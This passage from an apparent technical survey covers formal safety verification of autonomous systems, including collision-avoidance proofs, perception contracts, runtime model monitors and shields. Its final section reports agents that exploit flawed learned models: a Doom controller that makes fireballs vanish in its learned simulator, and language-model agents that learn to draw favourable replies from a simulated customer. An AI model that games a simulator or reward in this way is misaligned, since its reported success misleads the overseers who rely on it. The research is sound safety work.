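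Other simplifications could hide real failures. The model excludes turns, sensor errors, a second intruder, and an intruder with its own collision avoidance system. The comparison also covers only the table, although ACAS X can adjust the table's scores in flight, for example when the ground is close. It covers the table only at the listed points, and interpolation between them can select advice that isn't the best choice at any neighbouring point. Jeannin and colleagues (2016) therefore call the comparison a thorough test of the table rather than a verification. The proof about the safe regions holds between the points, but nobody had yet proved that the interpolated advice stays inside those regions.

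### Letting the other aircraft manoeuvre

The assumption of a straight-flying intruder is probably the most serious of these, since a pilot who sees another aircraft approaching is likely to manoeuvre. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) dropped this assumption by modelling the encounter as a *hybrid game*, in which each pilot makes independent decisions. They proved that the pilot with ACAS X has a winning strategy, a way to respond that avoids a near mid-air collision whatever the intruder does within its limits. As with the game that computes a shield, this is useful even if the intruder isn't hostile, because a confused pilot can make equally bad choices.

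They proved seven versions, and the effort shows what each detail cost.

| Advice in the model | Intruder | Steps in the proof script | Time to check the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instruction, followed forever | Flies straight | 163 | 18 seconds |
| One instruction, followed forever | May change vertical speed | 196 | 35 seconds |
| One instruction, followed forever | May turn | 242 | 35 seconds |
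| One instruction, for a limited time | Flies straight | 540 | 112 seconds |
| One instruction, for a limited time | May change vertical speed | 724 | 319 seconds |
| With follow-up advice | Flies straight | 3,402 | 1,786 seconds |
| With follow-up advice | May change vertical speed | 2,782 | 1,404 seconds |

Modelling follow-up advice added far more to the proof than modelling a manoeuvring intruder. The figures in the last row are lower than those in the row above because the researchers had learned from the earlier proof how to organise the later one, so the figures partly reflect their skill. The checking times are also short compared with the time people spent finding the strategies and simplifying the arithmetic.

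The intruder can still turn only in the model with a single instruction, and in no version can it both turn and change its vertical speed. The proofs also require the pilot's own aircraft to be more manoeuvrable than the intruder. Without a bound on the intruder's acceleration, no strategy could guarantee safety, because a sufficiently agile aircraft can always catch a slower one.

All the counts above come from "run 13", a development version of ACAS X. The standards organisation RTCA published the requirements for the airliner version in 2018, three years after the first comparison, so the 15 billion counterexamples don't describe the finished system. The safe regions don't depend on the table, so anyone with a newer table can repeat the comparison without a new proof, as long as the formulas still cover all the advice it can give.

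### When nobody can write the model

ACAS X takes in numbers such as distance and speed, but a controller that steers by camera takes in images, so a model of its environment would have to specify which images can occur in each state. Even an 8-by-16-pixel greyscale image, the size used in one aircraft taxiing benchmark, has about 10³⁰⁸ possible versions if each pixel can have 256 shades. A camera would never produce most of them, but nobody knows how to write a rule that picks out the real views of a runway in every kind of light and weather.

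Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois avoids the images by modelling only the errors they cause. The group's *perception contract* is a function *M* that gives, for each true state *x*, a set *M*(*x*) of estimates that the perception software might produce. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two things of it:

1. *Conformance*: in every state and lighting condition that the contract covers, the software's estimate is in *M*(*x*).
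2. *Correctness*: the system stays safe if the estimate can be anything in *M*(*x*).

The corridor robot from earlier had to start braking while a person was still more than 1 metre away. If a contract guarantees that the robot's camera misjudges distances by at most 0.2 metres, the robot is safe if it brakes whenever the camera shows 1.2 metres or less. This proof works for any camera and any neural network that meet the contract. A looser contract is easier for the software to meet, but if the error could be 5 metres, the robot would have to brake almost everywhere in the corridor.

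Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. The aircraft starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point and 120 metres up, and must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes as it descends. A neural network finds runway landmarks in each image, and a second program calculates the aircraft's position from them. The researchers varied the ambient brightness and the sun's angle. Their algorithm learns a contract from sampled images and calculates everywhere the aircraft could go under that contract. If the aircraft could leave the boxes, the algorithm excludes lighting conditions that cause large errors, divides the starting positions into smaller groups, and tries again.

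After 12 rounds, the algorithm found a set of lighting conditions under which it could prove that every landing stays inside the boxes, provided the software conforms to the contract. In 30 random simulated landings under these conditions, the aircraft never left the boxes. Under the excluded conditions, it left them in eight of ten landings. Surprisingly, the excluded conditions included normal daylight at a certain sun angle, which produced enough glare to hide the runway markings. An engineer could use this result, for example, to tell pilots not to rely on the system at that sun angle.

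The software doesn't fully conform to the contract, which weakens the proof. The researchers aimed for at least 90 percent conformance and measured 92.4 percent on about 40,000 samples. In the 30 simulated landings, 98.6 percent of the estimates were inside the contract. On average, about 14 estimates per landing were errors that the proof doesn't allow for, and in one landing the aircraft left the region it was calculated to stay in. The errors did no harm in these runs, but the proof doesn't explain why. The conformance figure also applies only to conditions like those in the samples. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) similarly criticises an earlier vision study for relying on measured precision without a formal bound on how many errors its model covers.

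Lin and colleagues came closer to full coverage for an aircraft that taxis by camera. They collected the errors a neural network made on simulated runway images and asked how large an error the controller could tolerate if the worst possible error occurred at every moment. They proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway for 20 seconds if the errors remained within bounds that covered 99.68 percent of those observed. With bounds that covered 99.7 percent, the proof failed for the original controller but succeeded for one with different settings. The proof excludes the errors on about one image in 300 and assumes the worst within the bounds, so the true risk could be higher or lower than the proof suggests.

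Engineers can also use a contract while the system runs, by working backwards from an estimate to the states that could have produced it. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) made a simulated car act as if the riskiest of these states were the true one, which prevented the safety violation in 33 of 45 scenarios.

### Proving the parts separately

A proof about a long task can be much cheaper if engineers divide the task into parts. Suppose the delivery robot has to cross ten corridors like the first one. Instead of building one model of the whole route, its owners can reuse the result for a single slow crossing, where the risk *ε* of a fall is 0.012. If each crossing ends in a state from which the next can safely begin, the risk over *k* corridors is at most

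1 − (1 − *ε*)ᵏ

which is about 0.11 for ten corridors. The owners need only the eight-state model, however long the route is.

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues applied this idea to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that guides aircraft along taxiways by camera. The network estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91 percent of bright images but only 54 percent of dark ones. They therefore built a separate Markov chain for each lighting condition, using the network's measured error rates as probabilities. For each chain, they calculated a summary of what can happen in 20 time steps. They could then combine these summaries in any order.

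For an aircraft that very probably starts on the centreline and points straight ahead, the worst-case probability of straying too far was:

| Light in the two 20-step stages | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| One model for both kinds of light | 0.307 |

With only the single model in the last row, the researchers would have missed both the good performance in bright light and the very poor performance in the dark. The extra detail required little computation here. The summaries took about 80 seconds to calculate and only had to be calculated once, after which the researchers could analyse sequences of any length with little further work. The model checker PRISM needed 482 seconds for a single sequence of 64 bright stages when it treated the sequence as one large model.

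When nobody knows in advance how the light will change, Watson and colleagues can still bound the risk with the formula above, using a value of *ε* that holds for both kinds of light. This bound can be very loose because it treats every stage as the worst one. Their model also draws a new error at each step, with probabilities that depend only on the aircraft's position and heading and the kind of light. Real errors may persist, since the same patch of glare can cause the network to make errors on many images in a row, and the true risk could then be higher.

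### Certificates that are cheap to check

A *certificate* is a function that lets a checker confirm safety by looking only one step ahead. For the slow corridor robot, let *V* be 1 in the stairwell and 0.002 times the number of remaining steps elsewhere. It starts at 0.012. At each position, the checker confirms that *V* doesn't increase on average:

0.998 × *V*(next position) + 0.002 × 1 ≤ *V*(current position)

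If this holds everywhere, the probability that *V* ever reaches 1 is at most the starting value of *V*, so the robot's risk of a fall is at most 0.012. The checker never has to follow a whole crossing. Mathematicians call a quantity that doesn't increase on average a *supermartingale*.

Such a function is hard to find for a complicated system, but a neural network can learn one. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022), Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues trained one network to control a system and another to act as its certificate. The certificate gives a lower bound on the probability that the system reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state, with no time limit. A mistake in training can't produce a false proof, because the checker rejects any certificate that doesn't satisfy the inequality. Žikelić extended the method to longer tasks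 in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023), learning a controller and a certificate for each sub-task and combining them into one guarantee.

Certificates don't remove state explosion, however, because the inequality has to hold in every state the model allows, and each added variable gives the checker more to cover. The researchers tested their methods on three reinforcement learning tasks and a simulated set of nine rooms, which are much simpler than an aircraft with a camera.

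### Image models built for verification

A more direct approach to cameras is to learn a model of their images, designed so that a verifier can handle it. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) trained small neural networks to generate what a camera would see in a given state. The only other inputs are a few physical quantities, such as lighting, each with a fixed range. A proof can therefore cover every image the model can generate under those conditions, and people can read the conditions.

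The test used a simulated car that must brake before it hits a stationary obstacle, with the possible distances and speeds divided into 10,000 cells. An earlier image model for colour pictures had 3.86 million parameters, and its proof problem didn't fit in the memory of a high-end graphics processor. The new model has 29,000 parameters and matches held-out pictures much better, with a structural similarity of 0.82 instead of 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match. The more faithful model was also easier to verify, so the difficulty of verifying a model can come from poor design rather than realism.

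In 550 hours of computing on such processors, the researchers proved 4,677 of the cells safe and found crashes in 3,498. They had not yet analysed most of the other 1,825. The last cells will probably take the longest. In an older greyscale version of the benchmark, the first 80 percent of cells took 160 hours to resolve and the rest took another 880. If the colour version follows the same pattern, a complete result will take about 3,600 hours. That result will apply to pictures the model can produce, and no proof connects these to what a real camera would record.

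Much of the remaining difficulty of verification comes from the car's own neural network. To obtain these results, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the benchmark's original network for judging distance with a smaller one of a different type. In ten hours, they could verify 120 cells with the smaller network but only ten with the original. But the smaller network's average error was 38 centimetres, compared with 17 for the original. A developer who wants a proof may therefore have to accept a car that judges distances less accurately.

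## What a guarantee is worth when the model is wrong

No environment model is exactly right, but a proof about a slightly wrong model can still tell us something about the real environment.

### How errors add up

Suppose an agent follows a fixed policy for *H* steps. In each state, the model gives a probability distribution over next states, and the true distribution differs from it by at most *e* in *total variation*. This means that the model is never wrong by more than *e* about the probability of any set of next states. Then

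|P(violation in reality) − P(violation in the model)| ≤ *He*

We can see why by replacing the model with reality one step at a time. At first the model determines all *H* steps. Then reality determines the first step and the model determines the rest, then reality determines the first two, and so on. Each replacement changes a single step. Each state that step could lead to has some probability, between 0 and 1, of a violation by the end. The overall probability of a violation is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how likely the agent is to reach each state. The replacement changes only the weights, which shift by at most *e*, so the average also changes by at most *e*, and *H* replacements change it by at most *He*. Reinforcement learning researchers call results of this kind simulation lemmas.

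If the corridor robot's true risk per slow step is 0.003 instead of 0.002, *e* is 0.001. A crossing takes six steps, so the total risk is at most 0.012 + 0.006 = 0.018. The exact figure, 1 − 0.997⁶, rounds to 0.018, so the robot still meets its limit of 0.02. If the true risk per step is 0.004, the total is about 0.024, which exceeds the limit.

The bound is almost exact here because all the error consists of extra falls. Suppose instead that the model leaves out the wheels spinning on the spot once in a thousand steps. Then *e* is again 0.001, but the risk of a fall during a crossing rises by only about 0.00001. The bound has to allow for the worst kind of error, so it is often far too pessimistic.

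Dalrymple and colleagues give a simpler bound for a policy that provably satisfies its specification in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most *e* at each of *n* steps, the policy satisfies the specification in reality with probability at least

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

This multiplication is valid only if the limit *e* holds at every step, whatever happened before. The bound also treats every model error as a violation. With *e* = 0.0001, the bound is 0.99 for 100 steps but only 0.37 for 10,000 steps, which a robot making ten decisions a second completes in 17 minutes. To keep the bound at 0.99 for a year, *e* would have to be about 3 in 100 billion. By the 3/*n* rule, confirming this by testing would take about 300 years of operation without a single model error. Engineers can therefore use these bounds for short tasks, but for long ones they need a reason to think that most model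 errors are harmless.

Total variation is also a poor measure of error for continuous motion. If a hybrid system predicts that a robot will stop after exactly 25 centimetres and it stops after 26, the predicted and actual distributions don't overlap, so *e* is 1, the maximum. Engineers can instead use a model that allows any stopping distance from 20 to 30 centimetres and prove safety for all of them.

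### Proofs over a set of models

An interval MDP does the same for probabilities. If the risk per slow step is between 0.001 and 0.003, the worst-case risk for a crossing is 0.018. The modeller can set a different range for each transition, so a wide range for wheel spin doesn't require a wide range for falls.

Probability ranges that include zero need special care. Suppose a robot waits for a door that opens each minute with a probability between 0.001 and 0.01. The door will eventually open with probability 1. If the range is 0 to 0.01, the door may never open. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that standard verification techniques extend to interval models, but that ranges including zero turn the problem into something closer to a game against the environment, which requires a more specialised method.

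The ranges often come from data. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Run the system and count how often each transition occurs.
2. Calculate a confidence interval for each transition probability.
3. Solve the resulting interval MDP, which gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability of interest.
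4. If the bounds are too far apart, collect more data and repeat.

Suppose the corridor's owners hang up the net again and record ten falls in 5,000 slow steps. That rate matches the model's risk of 0.002, but the 95 percent upper bound on the risk is 0.0034, just above the 0.00336 the robot can tolerate. They collect more data, bringing the total to twelve falls in 6,000 steps. The upper bound is now 0.0032, and the robot seems to pass.

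But these owners looked at the result, didn't like it and carried on collecting data. That gave them two chances of a lucky result, so they can no longer claim 95 percent confidence. Kueffner and colleagues found the same error in most earlier work on this procedure, where it invalidates the proofs of correctness. With some common kinds of interval, someone who keeps collecting data and looking at the result will, with probability 1, eventually see an interval that excludes the true value. Kueffner and colleagues solve this with a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with the stated probability, however long the series continues, so the owners can look as often as they like. Their tool also needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best, partly because it no longer treats each round as a separate experiment.

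The procedure also requires some knowledge of which transitions are possible. Suppose a tester tosses a coin many times and sees only tails. The probability of eventually seeing heads is 0 if the coin can never land heads, but 1 if each toss has even a one-in-a-billion chance of heads, and no finite number of tails can rule out the second case. Kueffner and colleagues conclude that no guarantee about unlimited time is possible in general unless the modeller knows either which transitions can occur or the smallest probability that a possible transition can have. Data can still bound the risk over a short task. If 3,000 steps in a warehouse pass without a forklift, the 95 percent upper bound on the probability of meeting one is about 0.001 per step, which adds at most 0.006 to the risk of a six-step trip.

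### Errors with a common cause

Separate intervals for each transition can be much too cautious. Suppose the owners don't assume that all six cells of the corridor are equally slippery. They then have only 1,000 of their 6,000 steps for each cell. Two falls in 1,000 steps give an upper bound of 0.0063 on the risk of falling, and a robot that faced this risk in every cell would fall in 3.7 percent of crossings, nearly twice the limit. The bounds would have to be even higher to give 95 percent confidence in all six together.

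If the risk in every cell depends on the same floor coating, the owners can combine the data and get a much lower bound of 0.0032. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) generalise this idea in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*. They write each transition probability as a formula with shared parameters, such as friction, and use all the data to limit the parameters' possible values. They use sound approximations because the resulting models are harder to solve, and their estimates were still substantially tighter than those from separate intervals.

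The assumption that the cells share a parameter could also be wrong. If a leaking pipe makes one cell worse than the others, the combined figure is too low for that cell. The error would hardly matter for a robot that crosses every cell once, but it would matter for one that often has to wait beside the pipe.

### When reality is outside the set

If the true environment isn't in the set, the proof doesn't apply, but the result may still be nearly right if the environment is close to something in the set. For example, a true risk of 0.004 is 0.001 above the range used in the corridor proof, so the earlier bound adds 6 × 0.001 to the worst case of 0.018 and gives 0.024. But this calculation requires knowing how far the true environment is from the set, and someone who knew that would have widened the set to include it.

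Confidence intervals only partly address the problem of a wrong model. A method for producing 95 percent confidence intervals will exclude the true value at most one time in twenty, as long as the environment stays as it was during data collection.

### Checking the model while the agent runs

A model monitor checks for signs of a mismatch between the model and the real system during operation. The best-developed version is ModelPlex, which Mitsch and Platzer (2016) built for hybrid systems.

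Their example is a water tank, simpler than the one in the shielding experiments. At least once every *T* seconds, a controller reads the water level *x* and chooses a flow *f*, positive to fill the tank and negative to drain it. The level must never exceed a maximum *m*. Let *x*₀ be the level at one reading and *x*₁ the level *t* seconds later. The observed change fits the model if

−1 ≤ *f* ≤ (*m* − *x*₀)/*T*
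and *x*₁ = *x*₀ + *f* × *t*
and *x*₀ ≥ 0, *x*₁ ≥ 0, 0 ≤ *t* ≤ *T*

The first line checks that the controller chose a flow the proof allows. The second checks that the water behaved as the differential equation predicts. The last checks that the level is physically possible and that the controller ran on time.

ModelPlex derives this formula automatically from the logical statement that some run of the model leads from the old state to the new one. This statement is hard to test in real time because the model contains loops, free choices and differential equations. A theorem prover therefore simplifies it in advance until only arithmetic remains, and proves that whenever the arithmetic holds, the original statement does too. While the tank operates, the monitor only has to insert numbers into the formula.

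An alarm that sounds when the level exceeds *m* is too late, because the tank has already overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer also reject using the proof's invariant as the alarm, because once the invariant fails, the proof no longer shows that the controller can keep the tank safe. The monitor has to react to a departure from the model while the system is still in a safe state.

Suppose the tank holds at most 100 litres and the controller runs every second. At 99.5 litres, the controller may choose any flow up to 0.5 litres per second, and it chooses 0.4. If the next reading is 99.9, the change fits the model. A practical monitor also needs to accept readings close to 99.9, because no sensor is exact. If the reading is 99.7, the monitor detects a mismatch, perhaps from a leak, and a verified fallback action takes over. But if it is 100.1, the monitor detects the mismatch only after the tank has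 overflowed.

ModelPlex therefore has two other monitors that act before the water moves. The *controller monitor* rejects unsafe choices, much as a shield does. The *prediction monitor* checks whether the chosen flow would remain safe if the real system differed from the model by up to a stated amount. If the real flow may differ from the chosen one by 0.2 litres per second, a flow of 0.4 could take the tank from 99.5 to 100.1 litres, so the prediction monitor blocks it and allows at most 0.3. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares these monitors with an older design called Simplex, which also switches to a trusted controller but checks only the control decisions, not the physics.

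The prediction monitor's guarantee depends on the stated deviation limit of 0.2. Mitsch and Platzer say that no safety guarantee is possible if the real system could be infinitely far from the model. Without such a limit, their monitors still detect mismatches at each reading but not between readings, and the fallback can only try to reduce the damage.

### Warnings that come too late

An early warning is useful only if the agent can still act on it. The corridor robot, which travels at 1 metre per second, starts to brake when a person is just over a metre away, and its proof assumes that it slows by 2 metres per second squared. Suppose there is oil on the floor and the robot can brake at only 1 metre per second squared. After a tenth of a second, its speed is 0.9 metres per second instead of 0.8, and a model monitor reports the mismatch at once. But the fallback is to brake, and the robot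 is already braking as hard as it can. If the person keeps walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second, they collide about a third of a second after the warning.

The monitor worked correctly in this case. The harm became unavoidable when the robot came within braking distance on the oily floor, and by then no measurement had contradicted the model. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), which extends ModelPlex to systems with imperfect sensors, has the same limit. Its monitors detect a violation through its physical effects as early as possible, but recovery depends on a fallback that can intervene when the violation starts.

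Monitors of this kind are also poor at detecting wrong probabilities. They test whether the model allows an observed change, and the corridor's MDP allows both a safe step and a fall. The robot crosses safely 98 percent of the time if its true risk of falling is 0.004 per step, and 99 percent of the time if the risk is 0.002. A single crossing can't show which risk is correct, so the owners would need to count falls over thousands of steps.

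### Keeping several candidate models

The oil would have been less dangerous if the robot had treated an oily floor as a possibility from the beginning. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that does this. Engineers prepare several candidate models, each with its own safety proof and ModelPlex monitors. The agent then repeats three steps:

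1. Find the actions that are safe in every remaining candidate, and choose one of them.
2. Carry out the action and observe the result.
3. Discard every candidate whose model monitor rejects the observed change.

Suppose the corridor robot has two candidate models, one for a dry floor and one for an oily floor. It has to start braking when a person is 2 metres away, because on oil it needs half a metre to stop and the person can walk 1.5 metres while it does. If it brakes hard once in an empty corridor and slows at the full 2 metres per second squared, it can discard the oily model and let people come within a metre. The agent therefore becomes less cautious as it learns. In a more active version of the method, the agent deliberately favours experiments like this braking test.

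Fulton and Platzer's software can create new candidates from a verified model by changing its differential equations, controller and proof together, so engineers don't have to write each one from scratch. For instance, it can add a disturbance to the motion or make a stationary obstacle move in a circle. It can also learn simple linear equations from earlier runs and prove a controller safe for them.

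The main theorem is that the agent never enters an unsafe state if one of the original candidate models is accurate. The agent never discards the accurate model, because every observation fits it. Every action the agent takes is safe in all the remaining candidates, so it is safe in the accurate one and therefore in reality. The method also requires that at least one action is always safe in all the remaining candidates, which gets harder as engineers add more varied ones. For example, a robot may have no safe action left if some candidates include oil on the floor ahead of it and others include a forklift behind it.

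A further theorem shows that the probability of any wrong candidate surviving tends to zero if each one can always be refuted by some action that is safe in all the candidates, and the agent keeps trying such actions. In practice, the only action that would refute a candidate may be unsafe in that candidate. The agent then has to keep avoiding actions that are unsafe in that candidate, so it stays safe but remains more cautious than necessary.

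In the main experiment, a simulated car had to follow another car at a safe distance, and an unknown factor changed the effect of its accelerator and brakes. The factor was different in each of 1,000 training episodes but constant within an episode. The new method had no crashes, while an earlier single-model method from the same researchers had 204. The new method also earned more reward. In another simulation, a car crossed a junction with another car in it and then had to avoid a pedestrian who might step onto a crossing. The agent restored its full set of candidates at the start of the pedestrian task.

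The researchers made sure that the correct model was among the candidates, so the experiments confirm that the method works when this central assumption is true. They do not test whether engineers could do the same for a real road. A robot that discards the oily model after one good stop is also unprotected if it reaches a patch of oil ten metres later. To protect it, engineers would need to include a candidate in which the grip varies along the corridor, which a single good stop would not refute.

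The theorem also assumes the agent's measurements are exact, so a single faulty reading could make it discard the accurate model. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) relaxes a similar requirement for agents that use one model and see through a camera. Its system finds objects in the image and enforces a safe distance that allows for errors in locating them. The paper proves that the system stays safe if four assumptions hold: the object detector is never wrong by more than a known distance, the agent starts in a safe state and always has a safe action, the model of the environment allows everything that can really happen, and the model of the agent's own behaviour does too. The system never entered an unsafe state in four simple simulated environments.

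Hunt and colleagues seem too optimistic in calling these assumptions mild and reasonable for most practical systems, at least for the first and third. The camera software in Li and colleagues' landing simulations sometimes exceeded its error bounds even in the lighting conditions the researchers had selected. The third assumption requires a faithful model, as every shield does.

### Shields that adapt to noisy measurements

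A finite list of candidates can't include every possible slope of a railway track. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses one model with unknown quantities and proves in advance that a controller is safe for any correct bounds on those quantities. The shield starts with cautious bounds and tightens them as measurements arrive.

Suppose a train moves at 20 metres per second towards a point it must not pass. Its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second squared on level track, but a downhill slope could reduce that by up to half. The shield has to allow a stopping distance of 20²/(2 × 0.5) = 400 metres. If measurements show that the slope reduces braking by at most 0.1 metres per second squared, the distance is only 222 metres, so the train can start braking later.

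The measurements are noisy, so any bound from them may be wrong. If *n* independent measurements of the same slope have normally distributed errors with standard deviation *σ*, a bound that fails with probability at most *ε* is

average of the measurements + *z* × *σ*/√*n*

where *z* grows as *ε* shrinks. For *ε* = 10⁻⁸, *z* is about 5.6. With *σ* = 0.1 metres per second squared, a single measurement needs a margin of 0.56, which is worse than the original cautious bound. With 25 measurements the margin is 0.11. On a real track, the slope changes as the train moves, so the shield also has to add an allowance for the distance between each measurement and the train's current position.

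The shield has a *safety budget*, the total probability of failure that its designers accept. Each new bound uses up some of it. The agent can learn when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but it must decide without seeing the measurements' values, and it can't reuse a measurement at a later decision. Otherwise it could pick the measurements that happened to make the track look flat, a version of the mistake that Kueffner and colleagues found in earlier work.

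The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − *ε*, an agent behind this shield remains safe for as long as it runs, where *ε* is now the whole budget. This is much better than a guarantee that weakens with every step. It holds because the shield can be wrong only when it sets a new bound, and the budget limits how many it can set. Once the budget is used up, the shield keeps the bounds it has.

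The theorem applies only to what Feng and colleagues call a *compatible environment*. In such an environment, for some fixed values of the unknown quantities, the model allows every change that can really occur after a permitted action. The measurement errors must also follow the specified distribution, the designers' general assumptions must be true, such as a limit on how quickly the slope can change, and the shield must know the train's position and speed. The real environment still has to be in a set of models, but the set is now infinite and defined by conditions that people can read. An engineer could check the limit on slope changes against a survey of the railway. By contrast, Feng and colleagues consider the assumptions of Gaussian processes, a popular statistical method, nearly impossible to check by experiment.

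Adaptive shields were tested on four simulated tasks, one of them in two versions. In the first, a train carries goods back and forth over a hill. In the second, a train has to adapt to a new track in each episode. In the third, a robot with a lamp has to find a bridge across a river at night. The fourth is a version of aircraft collision avoidance in which the other aircraft either follows ACAS X advice or may do anything. The table gives averages over three training runs, and higher rewards are better.

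| Task | Reward, no shield | Reward, fixed shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Crashes in training, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on new tracks, irregular slopes and accurate sensors | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train on new tracks, regular slopes and noisy sensors | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot and river | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

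Agents with either kind of shield never crashed. Adaptive shields recovered most of the reward lost with fixed shields. In the river task, the robot couldn't cross with a fixed shield because it could never treat any part of the bank as the bridge. With an adaptive shield, it succeeded by learning to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge.

The absence of crashes is reassuring but can't confirm the guarantee. In all but the first task, the budget was 10⁻⁷ per episode, and by the 3/*n* rule, supporting that by testing would take 30 million episodes without a crash. The simulations were also designed to satisfy the compatibility conditions. In the aircraft task, the intruder either complies throughout or not at all, and the shield tries to infer which before allowing gentler manoeuvres. A real pilot might comply at first and then change course, which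 this model doesn't include.

The extra safety requires little computing time but some expertise. The shield added at most 15 percent to training time. The four tasks required 32 proofs, and software found 27 of them with little or no help. Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user could complete each of the other five in under an hour. A person must still decide which quantities are unknown and what limits apply to them.

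### Models that estimate their own reliability

Delgrange hopes to automate much of that work. His 2026 paper proposes *foundation world models*, large models that an agent learns from experience and reuses across tasks. Each part would come with an estimate of how far its predictions may differ from reality. These estimates would determine where the verifier can rely on the model and how many steps ahead it can look.

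The bound in *He* shows how this could work. If the estimated error in the warehouse's main corridor is 0.0001 per step and the agent accepts an extra risk of 0.01, the verifier can rely on the model for 100 steps. In the rarely visited shortcut, the estimated error might be 0.01 per step, and the verifier could rely on the model for only one step. It would mark the shortcut as uncertified, so the agent would avoid the forklifts there even though it had never seen one.

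The proposal includes a similar rule for learning. The agent would keep a set of models that fit its data and change its policy only if the new policy is better in all of them. When something new happens, such as a blocked corridor, a language model would write a new environment model as a short program. A model checker would look for errors in it, and the language model would revise the program until it passed.

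Nobody has built the whole system yet, and Delgrange acknowledges several obstacles. Existing estimates of model error are conservative and often assume that the agent has explored everywhere or that conditions stay the same. But as an agent learns, it changes where it goes and moves away from the data behind its estimates. Language models may write inconsistent programs, repeated verification may be too slow, and small errors in the model or the specification may grow from one revision to the next.

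The warning about unfamiliar places is the most promising part, since an agent can easily count how often it has been somewhere. Warning about familiar places that have changed is much harder. If the warehouse starts sending its forklifts down the main corridor next Monday, the agent will have thousands of safe trips there on record, so its estimate of the model's error will be at its lowest even though the model is now wrong.

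## Whether a capable agent will exploit what the specification leaves out

Delgrange's agent would avoid places where its model is unreliable. An agent that only seeks the highest predicted reward tends to go to those places, because the highest predictions are often too high.

Suppose the corridor robot can choose among 1,000 routes past the stairwell and takes the one its model predicts will stay furthest from the edge. Every route actually passes 50 centimetres from the edge, and the model's errors are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The robot will pick the route whose clearance the model overestimates most, and that route's predicted clearance will average about 82 centimetres. If the robot searches a million routes, the average rises to about 99, because a larger search finds a larger error even though the model is just as accurate.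 The owners can therefore infer little about the chosen route from the model's average accuracy.

### Training inside a learned game

Ha and Schmidhuber gave an early demonstration in *World Models* (2018), using a scenario from the video game Doom. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the agent has to dodge them for as long as possible. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and used them to train neural networks to predict what the agent would see next and whether it would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this learned version of the game and moved it to the real one.

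In Ha and Schmidhuber's first experiments, the controller found a way of moving that sometimes kept the monsters in the learned game from firing. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way, which is impossible in the real game. The controller also received the predicting network's hidden state as an input, which they compare to seeing the game engine's memory.

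Adding randomness to the learned game made such tricks less reliable. The scores below are the number of time steps the agent survived, up to 2,100. Scores from the real game are averages over 100 games.

| Randomness setting | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

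An agent that moved at random scored 210 in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the learned game had learned nothing useful. At the lowest randomness setting, the monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so that result is weak evidence of exploitation. The controller that made fireballs vanish is better evidence, because it had to find particular movements. The researchers had to test in the real game to find the best setting, because scores in the learned game only fall as randomness rises.

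Language-model agents show a similar pattern. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained agents to serve customers simulated by another language model. An agent trained with a very predictable customer earned more reward, and did so faster, than one trained with a more varied customer. But tests that included customers simulated by a different model indicated that the first agent's competence had declined. It had apparently learned to phrase its questions to draw favourable replies from the simulator it had trained with.

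### When a model ranks policies wrongly

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives the problem a precise definition. Let *J*(*π*) be the total reward that policy *π* earns on average in reality, with later rewards counting for less, and let *Ĵ*(*π*) be the total that the model predicts. The model is exploitable if there are two policies for which

*J*(*π*) > *J*(*π*′) but *Ĵ*(*π*′) > *Ĵ*(*π*)

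An agent that trusts the model would then prefer *π*′, although *π* is better. The paper proves that in finite MDPs such a pair almost always exists if the agent can choose from all policies, including ones that pick actions at random. The only exceptions are models in which policies rank exactly as they do in reality, and trivial cases in which every policy earns the same. The result still holds if the agent is restricted to nearly optimal policies.

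The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because the two policies might differ by a negligible amount of reward. The paper therefore also asks when both differences can exceed some tolerance *ε*. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, they can't do so as long as

planning horizon < √(*ε*/*e*)

Here *e* is the model's largest error in total variation, as in the earlier bound on violations, and the horizon is roughly how many steps ahead the agent considers rewards. With *e* = 0.001 and a tolerance of 1, the agent can safely plan about 31 steps ahead. To double the horizon, engineers have to cut the error to a quarter of its size.

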